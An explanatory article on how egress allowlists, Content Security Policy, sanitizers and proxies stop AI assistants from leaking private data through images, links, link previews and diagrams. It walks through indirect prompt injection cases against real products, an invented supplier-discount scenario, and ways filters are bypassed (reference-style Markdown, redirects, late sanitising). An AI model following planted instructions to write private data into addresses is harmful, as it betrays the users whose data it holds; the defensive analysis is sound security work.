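# Egress allowlists against data theft through content that AI assistants display

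## How can displaying an assistant's answer leak private data?

Egress means any request that leaves an application, browser or sandbox for the network. An egress allowlist is a list, fixed in advance, of the destinations these requests may go to; requests to any other destination are blocked. Makers of AI assistants use such lists against one kind of exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. In this kind, text that the assistant reads leads it to write a web address containing private data. The user's browser then delivers the data by trying to load a picture from that address.

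The method appeared soon after chatbots became popular. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes an early version by Roman Samoilenko. A website added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied from it. When the visitor pasted that text into ChatGPT, the answer included a single-pixel image whose address contained data from the chat. OpenAI began to mitigate the problem in December 2023.

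### Why a picture loads without a click

Chat assistants commonly format their answers in Markdown. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) describes it as a plain text format that grew out of conventions people used in email. John Gruber released it in 2004 with a program that converts it to HTML, the language of web pages. Asterisks around a word make it italic or bold. Words in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets make a link, and adding an exclamation mark in front makes an image instead.

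The model returns text to the host application, the program that runs the model, displays its output and carries out its tool calls. The host application converts the text from Markdown to HTML and places it in the chat window, which is usually a web page. Unless the page sets a rule to the contrary, the browser handles an image in the model's output just as it handles one that the site's designers put there.

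Under WHATWG's HTML standard, "By default, images are obtained immediately." A poisoned image can therefore leak data in a zero-click attack, meaning one that needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. A poisoned link can also leak data, but only if someone clicks it.

Data can leak even if there is no real image at the address. The browser sends its request before it receives anything back, and that request already contains the full path and query of the address. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, from the security company Checkmarx, demonstrates this with a request that reached the outside server even though no image appeared in the chat.

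### What an address can carry

A web address, or URL, has several parts, which the internet standard by Tim Berners-Lee and others names. Take the harmless address `https://photos.example/holiday/beach.jpg?width=400`.

| Part | In the example | What it does | Room for stolen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Tells the browser which protocol to use | None in practice |
| Host | `photos.example` | Identifies the server | Some: the owner of a domain can accept any extra name in front of it |
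| Path | `/holiday/beach.jpg` | Tells the server which item the browser wants | Plenty: a server can accept any path at all |
| Query | `width=400` | Passes extra values to the server | Plenty, and the usual choice in published attacks |

An address can also end in a fragment, which follows a `#` sign. The browser doesn't send the fragment to the server, so a thief can't use it to collect data.

Web servers commonly log the path and query of each request, so an attacker who runs the server can read any private data they contain by opening the log. Encryption does not prevent this, because `https` only protects the data on its way to the server.

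How much fits into one address? The capital and small letters, the ten digits, the hyphen and the underscore make 64 characters that can stand in a path or query without any special treatment. Since 64 is 2 to the power of 6, each character can carry 6 bits. Suppose the attacker has 2,000 characters to fill, a length that common browsers and servers accept:

2,000 characters × 6 bits = 12,000 bits = 1,500 bytes

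At one byte per character, that is roughly 250 words of English. The model can fit the same amount without any clever encoding. If it writes the words out, each space in the address becomes the three characters `%20`, so a five-letter word and the space after it take up eight characters, and 2,000 characters hold 250 words.

An image address that carries 1,500 bytes has little room for a long contract, but far more than enough for a password, a bank account number or an API key (the string a program uses to identify itself to a paid service). An answer can also contain several images, and ten with different addresses would carry 15,000 bytes.

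### How the instructions get in

The user has no reason to ask for such an image, so the request has to come from somewhere else, such as instructions hidden in an email, page or file that the assistant reads and then follows. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection the person typing is the attacker, but here that person is the victim, and the attacker may never touch the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the attack and demonstrated it against real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

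It works because the host application joins its own standing instructions, the user's question and the text of any retrieved document into one sequence, and the model continues from there. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on its source. As a result, a sentence in a stranger's PDF can influence the model as much as a sentence from the user.

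An attacker can easily hide the sentence from human readers by using white type on a white page, or certain Unicode characters that models read but many applications do not display. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists the Unicode trick among several, and also notes that a single poisoned document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, an assistant is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because there is then nothing to steal, nobody to order the theft, or no way to send the data out. People tend to overlook some forms of external communication. A chatbot that cannot send email or browse the web can still contact outside servers if its chat window loads images from anywhere, so Willison counts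 loading an image as external communication.

### An invented case, from document to server log

Suppose a small firm keeps its supplier contracts in a shared folder and gives its staff an assistant that can search it. A stranger posing as a new supplier emails a price list, and an employee saves it in the folder. The last page contains instructions, in white type, to end answers about prices with a small image whose address includes the discounts the firm gets from other suppliers.

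A week later, the purchasing manager asks the assistant which supplier is cheapest. The host application searches the folder, finds the price list and two contracts, and passes all three to the model. The model answers correctly, but it also adds a line of Markdown for an image on the stranger's server, with the discounts from the two contracts in the image URL's query string. The host application converts that line into an HTML image, and the manager's browser requests it. The server returns a transparent image one pixel wide and logs the time, the manager's network address and the discounts.

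The manager sees a correct answer and hasn't clicked on anything. No one has broken into the folder, and the assistant was allowed to read the contracts.

For this to work, the model had to both reproduce the planted image and fill in the private values. Models do not always do both. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) calls leaks through Markdown images a well-known vulnerability, and its test for them gives an attack half marks when the agent shows the image but leaves the values blank.

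### Products with no image restriction

The gap keeps turning up, for example in Dify, an open-source platform on which companies build their own chatbots. In December 2025 a researcher who writes as veganmosfet built a chatbot from a standard Dify template and gave it two PDF files to draw on, one of which contained hidden text (*Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*). When the user mentioned a certain topic, the chatbot retrieved the hidden text, the model followed its instructions, and the user's name appeared in the log of an outside server. By default, Dify's chat page would fetch images from any domain because it applied no Content Security Policy to them. Such a policy is a set of rules, sent with a web page, that tells the browser which sources the page may load from or connect to.

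HuggingChat, the chat application of the AI company Hugging Face, had the same weakness. In *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor describe uploading a file of quarterly revenue and costs to a chat, adding a web page of customer reviews, and asking how to win back one unhappy reviewer. The review page contained hidden instructions for the model to produce an image, and the quarterly figures appeared in the researchers' server log. PromptArmor reported the problem on 1 December 2025 and published it after getting no reply.

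Desktop programs can leak data this way too. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry that OpenAI supplied to the public catalogue of software flaws in July 2026, the macOS app for OpenAI's coding agent Codex automatically fetched remote images from the model's answers. An attacker could have obtained API keys, source code and data from connected tools. OpenAI fixed this by no longer loading remote Markdown images. Cline, another coding agent, also displayed images from untrusted domains in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Cline*, a security blog post, shows how that could expose a file of passwords and keys without the user's approval.

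These are researchers' demonstrations. The Codex entry lists no known use by criminals, and companies do not all agree that the behaviour is a flaw. When Checkmarx reported an image leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat in October 2025, Microsoft declined to class it as a vulnerability, saying that the attack needed several unusual steps by the user, did not work reliably, and ran into warnings it had added to reduce the risk. Those objections have some force against that demonstration, but much less against the invented case above or against HuggingChat, where the user did nothing odd. Microsoft has fixed other leaks. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports patches in September and November 2026 for three zero-click attacks on email data.

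### Why the control belongs outside the model

Models often refuse to leak data when planted text asks for it openly, but they can comply when the same request is described as something else. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave six models a dummy secret and had them read poisoned web content, with mock tools that only recorded what the models tried to send. The models refused ten kinds of openly worded attack. The researchers then asked for the same leak under another description, such as a mandatory integrity signature or a field in a configuration file. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% for the strongest wordings.

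Telling GPT-4o to keep the secret made little difference. Reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with a confidentiality policy and 38.1% without one, a gap that could be due to chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well resist these phrasings, but attackers can try others, and nobody can test them all in advance.

With an allowlist, the browser or other ordinary code compares the destination of each request with the list and drops the request if the destination is missing. The check doesn't involve reading the planted instructions, so their phrasing cannot change the result. In the invented case, suppose the firm's chat page may load images only from the firm's own server. The price list still misleads the model into writing the discounts into an image address, but the browser sends nothing because the stranger's server is not on the list. The main argument for an egress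 allowlist is that it can work even after the model has failed, because the model does not enforce it.

Willison, who has collected dozens of examples of such leaks, notes that vendors usually respond by blocking the route the data takes out. In 2024, for example, GitHub's Copilot Chat could leak code through images, so the company disabled images from untrusted domains (Willison, 2024).

An allowlist leaves the injection in place. A poisoned document can still make the assistant give a false answer, recommend the wrong supplier or show a link that the user may click. The list also protects only against destinations that are not on it. The strictest list is an empty one, which is in effect what OpenAI chose for remote Markdown images in Codex. Users of many other assistants expect to see charts, product photographs or pictures from the company's own files, so the makers of those assistants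 have to allow some hosts and write the list in a form that a browser will enforce.

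## What does a Content Security Policy permit and block?

A server can send a Content Security Policy (CSP) with a web page in a header, a line of information that the browser reads before the page itself. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the web standards organisation W3C, sets out how browsers must read and apply a policy. For a chat assistant, the people who run the host application write the policy, and it is in force before the model's first answer appears.

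A policy is a series of directives separated by semicolons. Each directive names a kind of request and then lists the permitted sources for it. This one has two:

`default-src 'self'; img-src https://images.example`

The keyword `'self'` stands for the page's own origin, which is the combination of its scheme, host and port. Another keyword, `'none'`, matches nothing.

Developers can also put a policy in the page itself, in an HTML `meta` tag. The header is the better place, because a policy in a tag doesn't apply to anything that comes before it. When a page has several policies, each request must satisfy all of them. An extra policy can therefore only remove permissions, so a model that can write HTML can't loosen the existing policy by adding its own.

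Developers who are unsure what a new policy will break can send it in the `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header, which makes the browser note violations without blocking anything. Whether or not the policy is enforced, the browser can report each violation to an address the developer chooses. W3C's procedure strips the fragment and any username or password from the blocked address but keeps the query, so the report of a blocked leak from an assistant contains the data the attacker was after. This helps the operator notice an attack, but it also means that an outside company hired to collect the reports will receive the data.

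### Which directive covers which request

W3C defines more than a dozen directives for the things a page can load. Five directives matter most here.

| Directive | What it covers | If the policy leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `img-src` | Images, including those that come from a model's Markdown | `default-src` applies |
| `connect-src` | Connections that scripts open, and the background "ping" that some links send when clicked | `default-src` applies |
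| `frame-src` | Other pages displayed inside this one | `child-src` applies, then `default-src` |
| `form-action` | The addresses to which a form on the page may send its contents | No restriction |
| `default-src` | Every kind of loading that has no directive of its own in the policy | No restriction on those kinds |

`img-src` governs the leak described so far. `connect-src` becomes important once code runs in the page. When an answer contains a whole running app, who writes the app's policy is a separate question. None of the five directives covers an ordinary click on a link.

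A specific directive replaces `default-src` for its kind of request rather than adding to it. Under the two-directive policy above, the page can't load images from its own server, because `img-src` lists only `images.example`. Developers who want to allow both have to repeat `'self'` in `img-src`. `default-src` also doesn't cover form submissions, so a page with `default-src 'none'` and no `form-action` can still submit a form to any address.

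W3C's advice on exfiltration gives two examples of policies that look strict but still leak data. One blocks all images, scripts and fonts but has no `default-src`, so data can still leave through kinds of request it doesn't cover, such as prefetching, where the browser loads something early because the user may soon want it. The other sets `default-src 'none'` but adds `img-src *`, which allows images from anywhere. A policy protects against exfiltration only as well as its loosest directive, which in a chat assistant is likely to be the image directive, since users expect pictures.

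### How the browser compares an address with the list

Before requesting an image, the browser compares its address with the policy's list of allowed image sources and permits the request if any entry matches. An entry can be as broad as `https:`, which permits every address with that scheme, or as narrow as the address of a single file.

1. **Scheme.** An entry that starts with `https://` matches only `https` addresses. One that starts with `http://` matches both, because W3C always accepts the move to an encrypted connection. If the entry has no scheme, the browser uses the scheme of the page.
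2. **Host.** The names have to be identical, apart from capital letters. A star and a dot at the front form a wildcard: `*.pics.example` matches `eu.pics.example` and `a.eu.pics.example`, but it does not match `pics.example` itself.
3. **Port.** This number identifies one service on a server, and addresses usually omit it because each scheme has a standard port. An entry without a port matches only the standard one, so `https://pics.example` does not cover `https://pics.example:8443`.
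4. **Path.** An entry without a path covers the whole host. If the entry's path ends in a slash, it covers everything below that folder. Otherwise the path has to match exactly.

CSP ignores the query string when it checks a URL against the allowlist. Allowlist entries can't include a query string, so a developer can't permit an image only when its URL has none. If the list contains only `https://cdn.example/logo.png`, the browser will still request `https://cdn.example/logo.png?discount=15`, or the same address with a much longer query. CSP therefore controls which hosts receive a request but has almost no control over what the request contains. Whether that is enough to prevent data theft depends on who can read the permitted hosts' logs.

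### What happens after a redirect

A redirect is a server's reply telling the client to request a different address. Websites often use redirects, for example when a file has moved or a user has to log in. If the browser checked only the first address, an attacker could look for a permitted host that redirects visitors to any address they give it, and use that host to reach a blocked address.

W3C requires the browser to check the URL against the same list before the first request and before following each redirect. If a permitted host redirects to an unlisted one, the browser blocks the second request before it reaches the network, and the image fails to load.

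After a redirect, the browser ignores the path in a policy entry, but the scheme, host and port must still match. An entry such as `https://cdn.example/charts/` normally covers one folder, but it covers all of `cdn.example` when the browser reaches an address there by redirect.

W3C made this exception to protect the users of other websites. For example, a social network might redirect `/me` to each logged-in user's personal page, such as `/users/anna`. A hostile website could load `/me` as an image under a policy that permits only `/me` and `/users/anna`, and see whether the browser blocked it. If the browser compared paths after a redirect, the result would show whether the visitor was Anna, and the site could then try other names. Because the browser ignores the path after a redirect, every guess gives the same result. W3C cites Egor Homakov's work on this kind of leak and accepts that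 the exception makes policies less precise, calling it a necessary compromise.

The second check happens only after the first server has answered, and by then that server has received the whole first address, including any data in the query. The browser also can only check redirects that it is told to follow. If a permitted server acts as a relay and fetches another address itself, the browser can't check that address.

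### Six addresses tested against one policy

Take an imaginary assistant at `https://chat.example`. It displays its own icons, photographs from a picture service that has servers in several regions, and charts from one folder on a file-hosting service. Its operators send this policy, here with line breaks to make it readable:

```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self';
style-src 'self';
connect-src 'self';
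img-src 'self' https://*.pics.example https://cdn.example/charts/;
form-action 'self'
```

Now suppose the model's answers contain images with the following addresses.

| Image address | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `https://eu.pics.example/cat.png` | Fits the wildcard | Loads |
| `https://pics.example/cat.png` | The wildcard requires a further name in front | Blocked |
| `https://cdn.example/uploads/a.png` | Right host, wrong folder | Blocked |
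| `https://cdn.example/charts/q3.png?discount=15` | Host and folder fit, and the query doesn't count | Loads, and `cdn.example` receives the discount |
| `https://eu.pics.example/old`, which redirects to `https://stranger.example/a.png` | The first address fits, but the second host is not on the list | The first request goes out and the browser blocks the second |
| `https://eu.pics.example/moved`, which redirects to `https://cdn.example/uploads/a.png` | Both hosts fit, and the folder no longer counts | Loads |

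The worrying address is the fourth, which does what the supplier's poisoned price list tried to do in the invented case. The browser allows it because the operators trust `cdn.example`. An outsider gains nothing if only the operators can read that host's logs. But if anyone can rent space there and see the requests for their own files, only the folder named in the policy keeps the data from strangers.

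Restricting a host to one folder gives only weak protection. The third and sixth addresses lead to the same file, but the browser blocks it when the model's output links to it directly and loads it when a permitted image server redirects there. An attacker would need to find a redirect like this on one of the listed hosts that also passes the data along. Operators can't easily rule that out for a service they don't run, so it is safer to assume the policy permits everything on each listed host.

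### The policy on Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft was among the first companies to use CSP against this kind of leak. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the attack, which started from text planted on a web page that the user was discussing with the assistant. An attacker could plant the text in a comment or an advertisement. The text made the model wait two turns of conversation and then add an image whose address contained a summary of the page and the chat, along with any passwords it found on the page.

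The author reported the problem on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. The earlier attacks no longer worked, and Bing Chat now had a CSP that permitted images from only a few trusted hosts, including `th.bing.com`, `www.bing.com`, `edgeservices.bing.com` and `r.bing.com`. Microsoft couldn't block all images because Bing Chat could create pictures on request.

The list is fairly tight. All four hosts are under Microsoft's own domain, and each entry names an exact host instead of using `*.bing.com`, which would have allowed every other Bing server too. Evidence of how well the policy worked is more limited. Embrace The Red observed it from outside, repeated the old attacks, and cautioned that the CSP might be only part of the fix. Those tests show that the browser no longer contacted the researcher's server, but they don't rule out data theft through one of the four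 Bing hosts. Willison has since collected several cases in which other companies' assistants leaked data through a host on their own allowlist.

### CSP was designed mainly against injected scripts

Browser makers developed CSP to defend against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into someone else's web page and visitors' browsers run it as if it belonged there. Most research on whether allowlists work has therefore been about scripts. W3C still describes CSP as a second layer of defence behind careful handling of input and output.

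In the best-known study, *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google engineers (2016) found 26,011 distinct policies in a Google index of about 106 billion pages. They automatically tested each policy for four faults: permission for scripts written directly into the page, no rule for plug-ins, a wildcard that admits any host, and a permitted host with a known way around CSP. They found that an attacker could trivially bypass 94.72% of the policies.

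That figure is weaker evidence about allowlists than it seems, because 87.63% of the 22,425 policies meant to stop scripts permitted scripts written directly into the page, which defeats the purpose whatever hosts are on the list. The 2,437 policies without such obvious holes are a fairer test. The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of these, and 41.65% had an unsafe host on the list. Across all 26,011 policies, 75.81% had an unsafe host.

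These hosts were mostly well-known and respectable. Of the 15 that developers permitted most often for scripts, 14 had something an attacker could use. Many offered an address that returns a script beginning with whatever function name the request contains, a common technique at the time for sharing data between sites. This doesn't harm the host, so its owner has no reason to remove it, but an attacker can use it to run commands on any page that permits the host. Very short lists were still quite safe, but the median policy permitted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies that long.

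These percentages don't carry over directly to images, because a script list fails when a permitted host can be made to return the attacker's code, while an image list fails when a permitted host lets the attacker see the requests it receives or passes them on. In both cases, the developer's mistake is to add a host for one useful file and thereby permit everything else on it. Weichselbaum and colleagues also warned that redirects make path restrictions unreliable as a security measure, as with the sixth address above. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues later followed the policies of 10,000 popular sites through the Internet Archive and found another weakness in lists that contained expired or mistyped domains.

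The Google engineers proposed replacing host lists for scripts with nonces. The server marks each of its own scripts with a nonce, a random value that changes every time it sends the page, and the browser runs only scripts with the right value. The engineers also proposed a keyword, `'strict-dynamic'`, that lets these scripts load others. W3C now recommends this approach under the name Strict CSP.

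A Strict CSP needs only two directives, `script-src` and `base-uri`, and neither restricts images. Nonces don't help, because the browser checks them on scripts and styles, but for images it can check only the address. A company could therefore follow the best current advice against cross-site scripting and still have a chat page that loads images from any server. The engineers also argued that the other directives help only if a policy already stops scripts, since an attacker who can run code can get around them. That argument is sound for cross-site scripting, but it applies less to an assistant whose host application turns the model's text into harmless formatting and images. The attacker there has no script to begin with, and `img-src` blocks the one open route.

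### Whether CSP should stop exfiltration at all

In the same year, *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP*, by Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, showed that specialists disagreed about whether CSP was supposed to prevent data theft. The Mozilla researchers who first proposed it had promised that visitors' data would go only to hosts the site had authorised. On W3C's mailing list, some participants replied that this had never been a goal, or that data could leave by too many routes for closing them to be worthwhile. Mike West, an editor of the specification, did not want to give up on the idea. Meanwhile, other researchers were building security tools on the assumption that CSP stopped leaks.

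The three researchers tested the assumption with prefetching. A browser must look up a host's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS) before contacting it, and many browsers do this early for links the user might click. CSP had no rule for these lookups. The lookup for `secret.stranger.example` ends at a DNS server that the owner of `stranger.example` can run, so the owner learns the word "secret" even if the browser never requests a page.

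The experiment used a separate test page for each combination of settings, such as the type of link and whether the page used encryption. Each page had a strict policy that permitted nothing except scripts from its own server, and each tried to send out a unique marker. The researchers opened the pages in twelve popular desktop and mobile browsers and watched their own web and DNS servers for the markers. All twelve browsers leaked under at least some settings, including the nine that supported CSP. The other three, among them Internet Explorer 11, did not support it, so their leaks are not evidence of how well CSP works.

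One of their results matters more for AI assistants than it did for websites in 2016. In five browsers, including Chrome, Firefox and Safari, an ordinary link could make the browser look up the link's host name before anyone clicked it. An attacker who could only post a fixed link on a page learned little more than when somebody viewed the page. But an assistant's model can write private data into the host name, and the lookup then leaks that data. The risk was smaller than it sounds, because the browsers disabled these early lookups by default on encrypted pages, which chat assistants normally use.

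Van Acker and colleagues also visited 879,407 pages on the 10,000 most popular domains. They found CSP in use on 31,364 of those pages, but only 1,322 of the policies, about 4%, would have stopped an ordinary request to an attacker's server. Few developers seem to have used CSP as an egress allowlist.

### What browsers have changed since

W3C's text now addresses the dispute by stating that CSP can reduce exfiltration if developers use it as an allowlist of servers. Under its rule for prefetching, the browser allows a prefetch that matches a source in any of the policy's directives. If the policy has no `default-src`, the browser allows every prefetch. On the imaginary chat page above, the browser could prefetch from `eu.pics.example` but not from the stranger's server.

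In September 2016, van Kesteren wrote on W3C's mailing list that CSP ought to cover DNS prefetching and that he didn't understand why it did not. In 2024, Mozilla fixed a DNS-prefetching flaw in Firefox, and an engineer wrote in the bug report that the specification's rule for blocking prefetches was broken. The W3C draft of August 2026 still has no separate rule for DNS lookups, so developers can't rely on CSP to stop them.

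Chrome 152 introduced a second mechanism, Connection Allowlists, in August 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026), a notice on Google's site for web developers. A site sends a header listing the address patterns to which the page may connect, and the browser refuses all other connections. A single list covers images, scripts and frames. Helme's *Connection Allowlist* explains that the check applies regardless of what started the connection. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* explains that the mechanism supplements CSP because developers find it hard to restrict destinations with so many directives and end up with broad policies. It also lists unintended behaviour in AI-generated code among the risks.

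*Connection Allowlists*, a proposal edited by Mike West, aims to deal with explicit exfiltration channels as a whole. West had defended the idea of exfiltration control a decade earlier. The new header removes the problem of the forgotten directive, but a request whose address matches a permitted pattern still goes out with whatever data it contains.

It also works only in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, so far. Other browsers ignore the header, according to *Connection Allowlist*, documentation from Report URI, a company that collects violation reports. The proposal is not a W3C standard, and West (2026) noted in February that neither Apple nor Mozilla had formally replied to requests for their views. In Safari or Firefox, an assistant still depends on its CSP.

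## Which leaks does the browser's policy leave to other checks?

A Content Security Policy takes effect only once the answer has reached the browser, and it covers only what the page loads. In the invented case, the model could have written the supplier discounts into a link instead of an image, and the policy would have let the manager open the link. The firm might also have put its assistant in a messaging app or a code editor, where the policy on its chat page has no effect. To stop these leaks, the makers of assistants have to check destinations at other points.

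### Four places to check a destination

The model produces plain text, which the host application usually receives a few characters at a time. The application can pass this text through an output sanitizer, which is code that removes or rewrites unsafe links, images and markup. The application then converts the text from Markdown to HTML. Some applications also rewrite image addresses so that the browser requests every picture from the company's own image proxy, a server that fetches pictures for the browser. The browser applies its policy when it loads the images. When the user clicks a link, the application can show the destination and ask for confirmation as a last check.

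| Check | What it can examine | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Output sanitizer | The whole answer, with the full address of every link and image | Markup it doesn't recognise |
| Image proxy | The full address of every image that the page requests through it | Links, and data sent to any host the proxy is willing to contact |
| Browser policy | The scheme, host, port and path of whatever the page loads | Query strings, clicks on links, and requests made by other programs |
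| Link check at the click | The full address of the link the user chose | Images, link previews, and links the user approves without reading |

An image proxy needs its own allowlist. The proxy hides the user's IP address from the outside server, but if it fetches every URL the page requests, it will send the discounts to the stranger. The browser's policy can't prevent this, because the browser contacts only the company's proxy. A proxy with an allowlist can be stricter than CSP because it can also reject a URL based on its query string.

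The sanitizer has the most information. If it runs on the company's server, it also protects every program that displays the answer, including programs without a CSP. It can also check where an address came from. *Untrusted URL monitoring*, documentation from Glean, a company that sells workplace assistants, describes a check that keeps an address if a trusted tool returned it, it is on a trusted domain, or the user typed it. The check treats an address as fabricated if it appears in no tool's output and nowhere in the conversation. It would treat the image address in the invented case as fabricated, because the model made up that address by adding the discounts to the stranger's domain.

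### Links that wait for a click

When a user clicks a link, the browser leaves the current page for another one. It doesn't load anything into the current page, so `img-src` and the other loading directives don't apply.

An attack on Slack AI in August 2024 used such a link. Slack AI uses messages in Slack, a workplace messaging app, to answer questions. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a user who has saved an API key in a private channel and an attacker in the same workspace who can't read that channel. The attacker therefore creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there.

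When the user asks Slack AI for the key, its search finds both messages. The model replies with what looks like an error message and a link to log in again, which has the key in its query string. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server. The link's text doesn't show its real address, and in PromptArmor's test the answer cited only the private channel, so nothing directed the user to the attacker's message.

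Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that all members of a workspace can search its public channels by design. That applies to the attacker's message, which was in a public channel, but the stolen key was in a private one. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings.

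Checking a link when the user clicks it gives them a chance to stop. Google used such a check in Colab, its online notebook service for running code. Embrace The Red found in 2024 that Colab put a Google address in front of each link in its Gemini assistant's answers, so that a click led to a confirmation page. Links to Google's own domains skipped that page, so an attacker could still have sent the user to a Google Meet call, for instance.

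Confirmation works only if the user can recognise a bad address. Many harmless links have long queries full of meaningless characters, and a model can encode a password to look like one of these queries. A check against a list of permitted hosts doesn't depend on the user's judgement, but it will also block many links the user wanted.

### Previews that follow the link first

Many messaging apps show a preview under a link, with the page's title and perhaps a picture, which requires requesting the page. According to Slack's documentation, quoted in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Slack crawls the links it detects. The crawler runs on Slack's servers, so no policy in the reader's browser can stop it.

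Link previews are mostly harmless when people choose the links they post. But if a model under an attacker's influence writes a link containing private data, the preview sends that data to the attacker as soon as the message appears, whereas without a preview someone would have to click the link.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a public test of this behaviour. People could have their own agent post a link to PromptArmor's test site, then check whether anything had fetched it and what data had arrived. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps, leaked data this way with its default settings for Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, a news report from February 2026, also names Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with agents from Copilot Studio. Volunteers chose which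 combinations of app and agent to test and reported which agent they had used, so the results are evidence that these combinations can leak data, but not of how common the problem is.

The simplest fix is to turn previews off for the agent's messages. OpenClaw has a setting for this, and PromptArmor reports that the data no longer reached its server once previews were off. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that Slack lets developers do the same for messages their apps post. In both cases, somebody has to know about the risk and change a default. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to offer the setting for individual chats and channels, which would let users keep previews for links from colleagues.

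Turning off previews still leaves a link that the user can click. A sanitizer that removes untrusted links before the agent posts its message deals with both previews and clicks.

### Editors and desktop apps

A browser enforces the CSP that a server sends with a page. A program that draws its own windows with the operating system's tools has no such page, so its developers have to write any restriction on images themselves. Many code editors use browser components for their windows, so a developer can give a chat panel a CSP, but the panel also works without one.

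Continue, an open-source assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code, loaded external images automatically until August 2025. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*, by the security firm VerSprite, describes two attacks. In the zero-click version, an attacker plants instructions in a comment in a code file, and the user asks the assistant to analyse the file. The model then writes an image address containing earlier chat messages. Before writing the address, it can also use its file-reading tool to fetch passwords and keys from the project's settings file.

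In the other version, the instructions are on a web page. Continue asks the user for permission to fetch the page, but not to load the image that the instructions later produce. In this attack, a user who agreed only to let the assistant read the page also ended up sending data to its author.

VerSprite reported the flaw on 20 August 2025, and Continue's developers released a fix the next day. The extension now prompts the user before it loads an external image, and it restricts access to certain files. As with links, a prompt is weaker than an allowlist because the user has to judge the address.

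Google's code editor, Antigravity, had a similar leak. In 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline*, the planted text looks like recovery steps for a failed software build. It tells the agent to list the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep keys, and display an image whose address contains one of them. The instructions request the image in five formats, so the attack may still work if a filter catches only some of them. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google already listed data exfiltration in Antigravity as a known issue.

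### Diagrams that load pictures

Some applications convert more than Markdown. Mermaid is a JavaScript tool that turns a text description into a diagram, and many assistants use it to draw flowcharts. The model writes the description in a block marked as Mermaid, and the application replaces the block with the diagram. A diagram can include a picture from a web address, so drawing it can trigger a request to an outside server. A sanitizer that looks only for Markdown images will let the block through as ordinary text.

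Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, found this in one of eight widely used coding agents, which they did not name. They intercepted the messages between the agents and their models, and where they could they studied the program code, looking for any special notation that an agent converts before display. They then tested the whole attack:

1. The user asks the agent to fetch the open issues, or reported problems, from a code repository. One of them contains planted instructions.
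2. The agent reads a settings file outside the project folder and finds an API key there. It doesn't ask for approval, because its rules allow it to read files anywhere on the computer.
3. The model writes a Mermaid diagram with an image address that contains the key.
4. The editor draws the diagram and requests the image, which delivers the key.

The user approved none of these steps. Coding agents often ask before they run a command or write to a file, but displaying an answer is not a tool call, so the agent did not ask. In four of the eight agents, the researchers could steal files from anywhere on the computer without approval. The other four leaked data by different routes. Someone had already reported the Mermaid flaw to the agent's maker, which has since patched it.

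On a web page, a strict `img-src` directive applies to every image, whichever component added it, so the browser would check the diagram's picture too. The same diagram can therefore be safe in a company's web chat but leak data in its desktop app.

### When the filter and the renderer disagree

A sanitizer has to recognise an image or link before it can remove it. The simplest kind searches the model's text for the usual Markdown brackets, but Markdown has other ways to write images and links. In the reference style, the text contains only a short label, and the label's address is on a separate line, perhaps at the far end of the answer. CommonMark also allows HTML tags within the text, so an image can appear without any Markdown brackets.

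The renderer, the code that converts Markdown to HTML, parses all these forms. If the filter detects only one, the others pass through and the renderer turns them into working images. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used reference-style Markdown to get links and images past Microsoft's filter.

Filtering the HTML after rendering is sounder than adding a search pattern for each newly discovered way to write an image, because each new pattern fixes only that form. After rendering, an image is an image element with an address, however the model wrote it. The sanitizer can delete every element and attribute that is not on a short list of safe ones and compare the remaining addresses with the allowlist. Developers need to filter the output of Mermaid and similar tools in the same way, or stop those tools from loading pictures. They also need to make sure that no later step changes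 the HTML, since that could create an image that the filter never checked.

### When the filter runs too late

A sanitizer that recognises every form of image can still fail if it runs too late. Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the application runs the sanitizer only once the answer is complete, the browser will request an image as soon as its address is complete and the element is on the page. The sanitizer deletes the image a few seconds later, after the data has been sent, and the user may see only a brief flicker.

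Filtering each piece as it arrives creates a different problem, because a piece may end in the middle of an image's address. The filter then recognizes neither half as an image, but the page joins them into one. The application can avoid both problems by showing ordinary words immediately and holding back each link or image until its whole address has arrived and passed the check. With reference-style Markdown, the wait can last until the end of the answer.

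On the web, a CSP gives some protection when the sanitizer runs late. The CSP is already in force when the first words arrive, so it blocks early requests to unlisted hosts.

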